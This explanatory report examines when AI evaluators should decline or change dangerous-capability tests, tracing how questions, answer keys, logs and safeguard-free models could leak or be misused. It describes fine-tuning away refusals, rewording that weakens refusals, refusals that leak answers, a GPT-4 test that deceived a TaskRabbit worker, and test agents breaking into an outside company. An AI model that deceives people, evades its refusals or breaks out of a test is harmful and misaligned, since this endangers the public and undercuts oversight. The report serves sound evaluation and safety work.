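# When AI evaluators should decline or change a test because its materials could be misused

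## What are the test materials, and how could they be misused?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers, the companies or groups that build the models, use the results to decide how to release a model and with what restrictions. For example, OpenAI treated the August 2026 versions of its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it gave them the same safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors a developer puts on a model) as the earlier GPT-5.6 release. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), many leading developers have promised to test regularly, both in their own safety policies and in voluntary commitments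 to the White House.

An evaluator is the person or organisation that designs or runs a test. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) expected tests to come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers to whom the developer gives access, and independent auditors who help judge whether a model is safe to release. They thought external evaluation was under-developed, but it has grown since. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests models for biological risk before release, and government institutes run their own tests. SecureBio also belongs to a consortium, led by FAR.AI, that won a tender to help the European Commission track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The consortium's work includes fitting existing tests into the Commission's assessments, so the tests will pass from one organisation to another.

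To test whether a model knows something dangerous, evaluators have to write questions, work out the correct answers and record the model's replies. In this report, test materials are everything a test uses or produces, and a hazardous artefact is any test material that would help someone cause harm outside the test. Protections are measures that keep test materials from being misused, such as access limits and deletion rules. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline a test if the protections are inadequate. Misuse is a concern outside biology too. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems could come to pose catastrophic risks, thinks its own research could plausibly be dangerous in the wrong hands at times, and limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

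### Why evaluators ask for a model without its safeguards

A test score describes a whole system, not just a model. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's plan for its working group on biological tests (NTI, 2026), a result describes one configuration, including its tools, settings and safeguards, under one procedure. Changing the safeguards can change the score completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model on a set of long-form biology questions. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, the model beat the human experts.

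A zero of that kind measures a model's willingness, which outsiders can change. Anyone can download an open-weight model like gpt-oss and retrain it. With one extra stage of training, the OpenAI team brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and kept general ability intact. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, an attacker has to find wording that gets past the safeguards instead. So SecureBio asks for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to what the public will get and one without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model can still do if someone gets past the safeguards.

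A developer may switch off only the filter that blocks biological content, which leaves the model's learned refusals in place. A "railfree" or "helpful-only" model has neither the filter nor the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the release candidate refused outright a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The railfree version set a new high score on the task, using a method that SecureBio describes as known but inconvenient in practice. The evaluators would have learned almost nothing about this capability without the railfree version, but using it meant that there was a model that would do a hazardous task on request, and a record of it doing so.

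### One biology test, from first question to final report

In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Readers can use SecureBio's report on that week to follow one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and see what it produces at each step.

The test materials include 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory virology, especially why an experiment has gone wrong. For safety, the questions leave out overtly hazardous material, though they do cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. The materials also include an answer key. SecureBio grades its question-and-answer tests against either a list of correct options or a rubric, which for one sister test specifies what an answer must and must not contain. SecureBio says it does not give developers the solutions to its private tests, and that it keeps a holdout set of questions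 it shares with no outside body.

Human specialists then take the test, often with each person taking only part of it, to provide a baseline for the model's score. This adds a file of expert attempts to the test materials.

The evaluator also needs the model, and for this week OpenAI turned off the biological content filter. The login to such a model also needs guarding. SecureBio ran the newer version at its highest reasoning setting. Such choices are part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's strongest performance, and they leave behind prompts, settings and software. The team asked the model every question at least ten times, so this test produced at least 3,220 recorded answers. The model scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any of the specialists who had taken the test, and refused no questions.

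Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. These transcripts are probably the least predictable test material, because nobody chose the topics in advance to limit leakage. The scientists found that rewording a request could weaken a refusal. Even a log of refusals could be misused, because they and their colleagues found that the model sometimes declined, offered a safer alternative, and satisfied much of the original request while describing the alternative.

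The last product is the public report, which contains overall scores and a description of the method. Where it quotes one of those refusals that leak information, placeholders replace the dangerous objective and the correct answers.

Tests produce more material when the model works as an agent, using software tools to finish a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tasks, each matching a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The agent receives a prompt and tools, and a program checks its submission against criteria set beforehand. Biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks and were paid 200 dollars per finished task. These tests leave behind scored attempts by both people and models.

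Some tests are much more hazardous than others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, sorts biology tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of work that applies directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The Virology Capabilities Test is in the middle group.

### When true information is dangerous

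The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he describes matter for testing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because this shortens the long search among possible methods for anyone who wants to do harm.

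The word "true" in the definition matters because a model's raw answers mix right and wrong, and a reader without expertise cannot tell which is which. An answer key, or a log with the answers graded, lets that reader identify correct information they could act on, so it deserves tighter protection than the ungraded answers.

Attention hazards also weaken evaluators' common defence that everything in the test is already public. Liu and colleagues make a careful version of this defence. They concede that publishing their tests may draw attention to misuse, but reply that they withheld the prompt for the most sensitive task and that the tasks concern capabilities already documented in the literature. Yet they attribute the models' weaker scores on that same task, evading DNA suppliers' checks, to the lack of any published protocol. That explanation is in tension with their claim that the capabilities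 are already documented. If no protocol has been published, a successful answer could be more hazardous than the prompt they withheld.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### Results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models

Shevlane and colleagues applied this thinking to AI tests. They worried that testers might spread dangerous capabilities, or speed up their development, by sharing their work, and they named four kinds of hazardous information: results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models. Whether someone could exploit any of these depends on their skill and money. For chemistry, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* offers a usable scale of potential misusers, from laypeople with shop-bought equipment, through small committed groups such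 as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, to states that can work for years.

Shevlane and colleagues fear that publishing a result showing that a new form of attack works could spur investment in weapons programmes. They recall a saying that the most valuable secret about the first nuclear bombs was that they could be built. States are best placed to act on that kind of knowledge alone. A layperson would gain more from learning which model to ask for harmful information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) therefore advises that reports should generally name the models tested, but should not draw undue attention to one that is good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded.

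Datasets are dual-use because someone else can fine-tune a model on them, which means training it further on the questions and answers to make it better at the subject. EBRC (2024), a consortium for engineering biology, also urged caution about datasets for probing chemical and biological models. In OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues included several public biology test sets in the training material for their deliberately dangerous model. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It is unknown how much of the gain came from the test questions, because the training material included much else. The model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. The team also notes that building some of its datasets probably took more expertise than a novice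 has. A leak would save others that work, though it would only help those able to train a model.

Questions without answers can be hazardous too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts for checking whether models refuse the right things, including 249 that cover the highest-risk information, which a model should refuse to give to anyone. A list chosen by experts and sorted by danger is close to a pure attention hazard. Leaked questions can also end up in a model's training data, after which a good score on a safety test no longer means much. This is one reason to keep a holdout set.

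Elicitation techniques range from prompts to full training recipes, and some are much easier to reuse than others. Anyone can copy a prompt. For the training of gpt-oss, OpenAI's team imagined an adversary with strong technical knowledge and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. Shevlane and colleagues ask for particular care with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. This seems right, because an attacker would be least likely to find those techniques alone. OpenAI published only an outline of its training method.

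Someone who steals a dangerous trained model can skip most of this work. Once they have the weights, the numbers that make up the model, they can run it without the developer's filters and ask it whatever they like. OpenAI did not release the weights of its retrained gpt-oss. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between evaluations that follow off-the-shelf methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model in a familiar way, and those where producing the dangerous capability is a research contribution in its own right, good enough for an academic conference. They say the second kind of work is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger properties to study them. The comparison is closest when the resulting model is highly capable and general-purpose, and such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

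The analogy holds in part: in both fields, researchers make something dangerous in order to learn about it, and an escape could undo the benefit. But the conference test measures only novelty, which is one part of the danger. Removing the refusals from a very capable model is now routine, yet the resulting model may do more harm if it escaped than a weak model made by a new method. The test also gives a mixed result for the gpt-oss experiment. Removing refusals required only existing methods, since "uncensored" versions of other open models were already in circulation, but the biology training used OpenAI's most effective internal techniques.

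Model outputs should be a separate category, in addition to the four kinds. Someone with laboratory skills could act on a good answer in a stolen log without training anything or breaking any safeguard. Answers can be hazardous even when the question is mild. In manual testing of GPT-5.6 Sol with the developer's outer safeguards off, SecureBio found that the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

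### Harm while the test is running

Shevlane and colleagues list separately the harm a test can do while it runs, even if nothing leaks. Their example is a test of GPT-4 in which evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Tests can distress the people drawn into them. In a more extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end with the model doing so. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems, as the evaluator METR later documented. Securing the files afterwards does not prevent this kind of harm, which calls for isolation and safety rules during the test.

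### A drug-discovery model turned to toxic molecules

An early example from outside AI testing shows how quickly people can create a hazardous artefact. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how AI for drug discovery might be misused. Its scientists had software that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity. For the talk, they made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered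 Drug Discovery*, reproduce the article's first page.

The authors withheld details of their approach from readers but made them available to the journal's reviewers. According to Ekins, the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details beyond those the authors had already left out. The team also stopped before narrowing its list of substances by computer or testing any of them, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told the magazine that this was right, because once the team had shown the threat, it had a duty to go no further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, was less impressed by the demonstration, saying that past programmes repeatedly show that what seems possible in theory may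 fail in practice.

The experiment produced a list of molecules and the knowledge that a tool for designing medicines can be redirected so easily. Her objection applies only to the list, whose value to an attacker is uncertain because nobody made the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the knowledge is a hazard whether or not any particular molecule is toxic. Withholding the list and the details protected them but not the idea, which was the point of the article, and anyone could get open-source programs that resembled the company's software.

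Publishing the article brought the authors worldwide press coverage and invitations from the White House and chemical-weapons experts. People who might guard against misuse learned of the possibility, but so did everyone else. Ekins still asks in his slides whether the article should have been published. He advises others to weigh benefit against risk before starting, and to ask whether the work should be done at all.

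## What have evaluators reserved the right to do?

SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every model assessment. Under one of them, it reserves "the right to modify or decline an evaluation" if "protections against potential harmful use of our testing are inadequate". SecureBio does not explain the clause further, so readers have to infer its scope from the wording and the surrounding principles.

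### The wording of the clause

SecureBio can use this right when protections are weak, whatever the subject of the test. It works on biological risk, so the clause would stop much of its work if a hazardous subject were enough to trigger it. As written, SecureBio could run a very hazardous test under tight security and refuse a milder one because the developer wanted to circulate the transcripts. SecureBio also does not have to wait for an incident, since the harmful use need only be "potential".

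SecureBio's phrase "our testing" seems broad enough to cover all the test materials, from the questions to the logs. Its wording applies less clearly to accidents. The July 2026 break-in by AI agents under test did harm, but nobody had used the testing to cause harm in the ordinary sense. An evaluator that wanted to refuse a test because of poor isolation would have to read that wording loosely.

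SecureBio also does not say whose protections it means. The neighbouring principles suggest it means the developer's. Under them, firms may not train on any part of SecureBio's tests, and SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a firm breaks its contract. If the procedures are that robust, it is hard to see when protections would be inadequate. Most likely, the clause covers cases where a developer or partner wants an arrangement that the usual procedures do not fit, such as running a private test on its own premises.

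But evaluators have security problems of their own. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near-misses. An evaluator that discovered a similar vulnerability while holding hazardous answer keys would have good reason to postpone its next test. SecureBio's wording allows this because it does not specify whose protections are inadequate.

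The clause lets SecureBio modify a test or decline it. Modifying could mean dropping the most dangerous questions, substituting a proxy task (a less dangerous task that needs similar skills), leaving the model's safeguards on, or letting fewer people see the answers. These changes would affect the findings in very different ways, and SecureBio doesn't rank them or promise to try one before declining. Declining most naturally means not starting a test, and it is unclear whether it also covers abandoning one halfway.

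The clause also permits SecureBio to refuse a test but does not require it to. SecureBio could judge the protections inadequate and run the test anyway without breaking a promise, so the public cannot count on it to refuse. Nor can a developer be sure that the test will go ahead. SecureBio has made a firmer commitment on money, which is never to enter an engagement in which any funding depends on the results.

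SecureBio also does not say how good protections must be to count as adequate, or who within the organisation makes that judgement. It does not commit to giving the developer its reasons or to telling the public that it has refused, and it does not describe any way to appeal.

### How the clause fits SecureBio's other commitments

SecureBio already controls its methods, its analysis and the writing of its public reports, so it could present most modifications as ordinary choices of method without a special right. The clause mainly adds the power to decline and advance notice to developers that a test may change for security as well as scientific reasons.

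It also balances SecureBio's requests for models without safeguards, which are likely to make its logs more hazardous. SecureBio promises to say in its public report if its access was too poor to judge some aspect of a model, but it makes no matching promise about poor protections. Its commitment to publish independently covers results fit for disclosure, and a test that never ran has no results, so a refusal could go unnoticed even if SecureBio kept every promise on the page.

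The funding rule has a similar gap. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. Its ban on funding that depends on results protects it when it finds something unwelcome, but not when it declines to run a test. A developer could follow the rule and still pay only for completed tests, in which case SecureBio would lose money by declining. SecureBio does not say how its contracts deal with this.

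The law limits this discretion. SecureBio says it makes every effort, with advice from counsel, to comply with applicable laws, such as export controls. These restrict the transfer of sensitive technology and technical information to foreign recipients. If they forbid sending certain test materials to a developer, SecureBio has to change or drop that part of the work, however good the developer's protections are.

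### Is the right part of the AEF-1 Standard?

Most of SecureBio's principles put into practice AEF-1, a shared standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1's subjects as independence, access and transparency, and records that METR staff contributed to the standard.

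SecureBio, which also helped develop AEF-1, divides its principles into those that fulfil the standard and "additional practices" that go further. It lists the right to modify or decline a test among the additional practices, along with holdout sets.

This fits the apparent purpose of AEF-1, which is largely to protect the evaluator's judgement from the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical reading of the standard, quotes its provision that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio meets the standard on autonomy by choosing its own methods and controlling its own analysis. An evaluator could argue that freedom to choose methods includes freedom to leave out an unsafe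 one, though this would be a weak basis for refusing a whole test. The provision on control is also written in the past tense, about an evaluation that took place, and an evaluator that had declined would have no finished evaluation to describe.

The AI Evaluator Forum returned to the subject in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Several heads of AI companies were then calling for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access like an employee's. The letter's signatories want companies to use independent evaluators, draw on several organisations with different expertise, allow openness about methods and findings, refrain from retaliation, and give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged staff. None of the five conditions gives evaluators the right to refuse a test because its materials might leak.

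The condition on retaliation comes closest. It would protect evaluators from reprisals for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods", and it includes funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of being paid even when they displease the company. An evaluator that swapped a hazardous task for a milder one could fairly claim this protection, but one that declined the whole test would have a weaker claim because it chose no method. The condition on access would give evaluators more sensitive material, which would make a right like SecureBio's more useful.

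### What other evaluators' terms cover

METR's recent reports set out its terms with developers in some detail, and these terms mostly determine who controls publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies could start running without permission, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information. Each company could redact its information, and METR expressly gave each the right to withdraw for any reason, without public disclosure, at any point before it approved the use of that information.

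Other agreements have set different terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Anthropic could veto the review altogether, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. All these terms apply to information that a study has already produced, so they can keep a hazardous detail out of a report but can't stop the study from producing it.

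Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns the risk that models covertly work against their developers, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. Apollo fears that evaluators will get too little access or too few resources, or that companies will ignore their findings. An evaluator with those fears is mostly trying to gain access, so a right to decline an evaluation is less pressing.

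UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the legitimacy of outside evaluators depends partly on their freedom to choose which risks to evaluate. This implies that they can leave some risks untested, but the freedom is meant to stop developers from steering them towards topics that make the developers look good. UK AISI also summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart to limit misuse through "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain a test's aim and method but withhold datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and knowledge of how to get past safeguards. The proposal addresses some of the same hazards as SecureBio's clause, but it restricts what evaluators share after they have decided to run the test.

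None of these provisions does the work of SecureBio's clause, which lets the evaluator prevent some hazardous artefacts from coming into existence.

### Has an evaluator used such a right?

SecureBio's principles give no example of a test it modified or declined under the clause. Evaluators do withhold hazardous material when they write or publish a test, as SecureBio did with its virology questions and Liu and colleagues did with their DNA prompt. The clause covers a different situation, in which a test has been proposed but the arrangements around it are inadequate.

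Outsiders might not hear about a refusal. SecureBio has not promised to announce one, and METR's pilot shows that a company and an evaluator can agree in advance to keep a withdrawal quiet. The issue might also be settled before any formal refusal. If an evaluator says in an early call that it will not hand over an answer key, and the developer accepts this, the right has had its effect without being invoked. So even if no cases were known, that would be poor evidence that the right goes unused.

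### Discretion or written criteria?

One reason to leave the clause open-ended is that evaluators keep finding new hazards, such as the refusals that leaked information in SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. A rule written before that discovery might have restricted access to the model's answers but allowed the log of refusals to be shared. A test also becomes more hazardous as models improve, because the same questions draw out better answers, so protections that were adequate for a weaker model may no longer be enough.

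Precise criteria could also reveal sensitive information. A published list of topics that an evaluator will not test would be close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since it would show people where to look. A more exact rule would also let outsiders infer more from each refusal. If everyone knew that an evaluator stopped only when a model could complete a particular dangerous task, a refusal would tell them that the model could do it. Outsiders cannot draw that conclusion under SecureBio's wording, because the evaluator might just as well have refused over a developer's careless file storage.

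This argument is much stronger against criteria that describe the hazard than against criteria that describe the protections. An attacker would learn no biology from a rule that only named people may open the logs, or that the developer must delete them by a set date. A rule can often describe even the hazard by category, as the Canadian proposal shows. SecureBio has a more definite standard for withholding material from its reports, based on a set of prompts it has classified as dangerous, on consultation with outsiders, or on both. It could refer to the same standard when deciding whether to run a test.

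The main argument for written criteria is that pressure can distort an evaluator's judgement. METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of its pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator in the same position that had to decide whether a developer's protections were "adequate" would have a strong incentive to be generous. Bak-Coleman argues that the hope of being invited back can sway an evaluator, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. An evaluator with a written threshold can at least tell the developer that its own rules leave it no choice.

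Open-ended discretion also makes it easier to refuse on a pretext. An evaluator might cite weak protections when it wants to avoid a result that would embarrass a funder or help the funder's rival. Developers' secrecy raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be sincere, but an outsider who hears only that material is "sensitive" cannot tell which reason applies. An outsider who hears only that protections were "inadequate" would likewise be unable to tell whether that was the evaluator's real reason for refusing.

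Written criteria can also fail. Bak-Coleman points to a question in AEF-1 about whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. METR's assessment of Anthropic could therefore record "No" even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals deal with part of this problem by asking about the recent past, and *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman's remedy is thus a better rule. But someone has to find the loopholes first, and a loophole in a conflict-of-interest rule does less damage than one that obliges an evaluator to run a hazardous test because the developer has met every written criterion. So written criteria work better as a minimum, below which the evaluator must refuse, than as a complete list of grounds for refusal.

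Criteria for refusing also have to develop from past cases, and nobody can learn from those cases if evaluators never explain their refusals, even in general terms. Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument about a different danger, the loss of human control over AI, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Evaluators have no settled practice to follow either. In discussions among government institutes, summarised by UK AISI, participants saw a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous capabilities easier to reproduce, and they left open what evaluators should share.

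The arguments for discretion justify keeping the trigger flexible, because hazards may be new and a published trigger may reveal sensitive information. They don't justify SecureBio's silence about who makes the decision, whether the developer hears the reasons, or whether anyone can ask for a second look. SecureBio could, for example, publish the job title of the person who decides without helping anyone make a weapon.

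## Which protections are needed, and when are they inadequate?

SecureBio reserves the right to decline a test when protections are "inadequate" but does not define the term. An evaluator could define it by tracing the test materials through an engagement and asking, at each point where someone could copy them, what would stop that person.

Suppose an independent evaluator has written 200 hazardous biology questions to test an unreleased model. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the evaluator reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions and receive answers. Outside evaluators commonly work this way, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The developer has switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so the model will answer.

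### Where the questions and answers travel

The evaluator first stores the questions and answer key on its own computers. Nobody needs the key until grading, so the evaluator can keep it on a machine with no network connection and give only the graders access. For everything else, the basic rule is least privilege, which means that each person gets only the access their task requires. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend this rule, along with hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

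The evaluator's login needs at least as much care as the network connection. Encryption can protect the questions on their way to the developer, but a thief with the login could ask anything of a model that no longer refuses. Hurel and colleagues describe an incident from August 2025 in which attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, then used the tokens to copy large volumes of data.

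Network encryption stops protecting the questions at the developer's server, where the model has to read them. The developer can record every question and answer there, and has some good reasons to review them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may want to check during the test that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing sessions and patterns of queries to catch anyone trying to copy the model. But every review exposes the hazardous questions to more of the developer's staff, so reviews meant to protect the model can make the test less secure.

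The usual protection is a promise to keep no logs, or to delete them by a set date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Some developers also offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers use this option for outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they follow it. A deletion rule also has to cover every copy. Backups are easy to forget, and so are conversations set aside for human review by safety monitors, which look for material such as hazardous biology questions.

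If the developer rents its computers, the cloud supplier might also be able to read the test materials. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever runs the computers can in theory see all the data on them.

The answers then go back to the evaluator for grading. In automated tests, another language model often grades them, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. If the grading model runs on a second company's servers, the evaluator sends that company the question, the answer and the criteria for a correct answer, which is more than the first developer received. Running an open-weight grader on an isolated machine avoids this. If people grade the answers, the evaluator can give each person only a share of them, on equipment it controls. Outside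 contractors need particular care. Hurel and colleagues describe how a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone. Nobody is known to have misused it, but any graded biology answers in the same folder would have been just as exposed.

The questions might also end up in the training data of a future model. Evaluators such as SecureBio ban this by contract, but accidents are common. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Leaked questions inflate a model's score, and if they are hazardous, the model might also repeat the content to its users.

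SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics to developers, so that they cannot train their models for particular tasks. This also has a security benefit, because a developer that learns its model scored 52 per cent knows that about half of the logged answers are right, but not which ones.

### Holdout sets and canary strings protect the score

Evaluators can keep a holdout set of questions private to help detect whether the questions they share have leaked into a model's training data. SecureBio regularly tests models on its holdout sets and looks for mismatches with their results on its other questions. If a model answered 70 per cent of the shared questions correctly but only 50 per cent of equally difficult holdout questions, the most likely explanation would be that the shared questions had leaked.

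Keeping the holdout set private is harder when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testing the model means sending the developer the questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, therefore created a "semi-private" set, which they do not publish but accept might leak through commercial APIs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the semi-private set and not the fully held-out one. SecureBio does not explain how it keeps its holdout questions from developers whose models it can reach only through an API.

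A canary string is a unique piece of marker text that the evaluator places in the test files. A developer that wants to keep test questions out of its training data can search for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a finished model reproduces the string, the model has probably memorised some of the files. SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests and also checks whether any tasks have leaked into the public domain.

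*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same 28-character string for its public files and its unpublished questions. Its maintainers first look for an exact copy of the string in a model's output, then for near matches, since the model may change a letter or add a space. If a model reproduces the string and the model's developers never had access to the public files, the maintainers conclude that the private questions have leaked. But it would be hard to establish that developers never had access to files that anyone can download. A separate string for the private questions would show more clearly whether they had leaked.

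Canary strings help only if the people training models look for them and act on what they find. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that they do nothing against a developer that leaks test questions on purpose to raise its scores. Such a developer could delete the string. Many test makers don't use canary strings. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four widely used public tests without one: ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU.

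Both methods mainly serve to keep scores meaningful. Most official advice to keep questions private has the same aim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends private questions or answers to reduce contamination, which occurs when test material in the training data inflates scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks for the same reason.

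Neither canary strings nor holdout sets stop a person with access from misusing the content, so an evaluator that uses both could have very trustworthy scores and poor security. An engineer who reads a hazardous question in a log can copy the dangerous part and leave out the canary string. At best, a canary string in a model's output shows that a leak has happened, perhaps months earlier. A holdout set keeps some questions away from outsiders, but it doesn't protect the 200 questions that the evaluator has already sent.

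### What if someone breaks a promise?

SecureBio says its procedures are "robust to harmful misuse" even if firms violate their contracts. This high standard is a good way to test whether each protection is adequate: evaluators can assume that someone breaks the promise behind it, then check what safeguards remain.

| What the evaluator relies on | What happens if someone breaks the promise |
|---|---|
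| The developer never receives the answer key | There is no promise to break, though the logs still hold the model's own answers |
| The developer receives only an overall score | There is no promise to break, and the score does not identify the correct answers |
| The login expires on the last day | Access still ends, unless the developer renews it |
| The developer keeps no logs, or deletes them | A full copy survives, and the evaluator may never find out |
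| The developer does not train on the questions | A later model may learn the content; a holdout set or canary string may reveal this afterwards |
| Staff and graders keep the material secret | The content is out, and the evaluator can only seek a legal remedy |

The evaluator is safest with material that it never hands over. In the biology example, this includes the answer key and the score for each question. The developer's computers have to process the questions and the model's answers, so after that point only promises protect them.

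SecureBio's claim may still be true of its own tests, but that probably depends as much on what SecureBio chooses to ask as on how it handles the files. Its virology questions leave out overtly hazardous material, so a developer that secretly kept them all would have a set of dual-use laboratory problems without solutions. The same file-handling procedures would be much less adequate for 200 openly hazardous questions.

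Withholding the answer key also protects less as models improve. When a model gets nine in ten questions right, the log of its answers is close to an answer key. If the evaluator asked each question many times, a reader could be right even more often by taking the most common answer to each.

A developer gains nothing from breaking these promises, since it already has the model without safeguards and can ask it anything. The concern is a dishonest employee or an outsider who breaks in. Either would benefit from finding expert-written questions and answers, because knowing what to ask is a large part of the expertise. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the protection would work against the least trustworthy person with access, however much it trusts the company.

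Contracts are still useful because they give honest staff rules to follow and can require deletion by a certain date, which shortens the time in which a thief could find the materials. But compensation after a leak cannot make the information secret again.

### Can each side keep its secrets?

Developers also have secrets to protect from evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues give each party a private set *P*, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set *R*, the information it needs from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, the two have a mutual privacy problem when *P*<sub>M</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>M</sub>. In the biology example, the evaluator needs a model without safeguards, which the developer would rather keep under its own control. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator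 is behaving properly and has good security, but if it gets that assurance by watching the test, it sees the questions.

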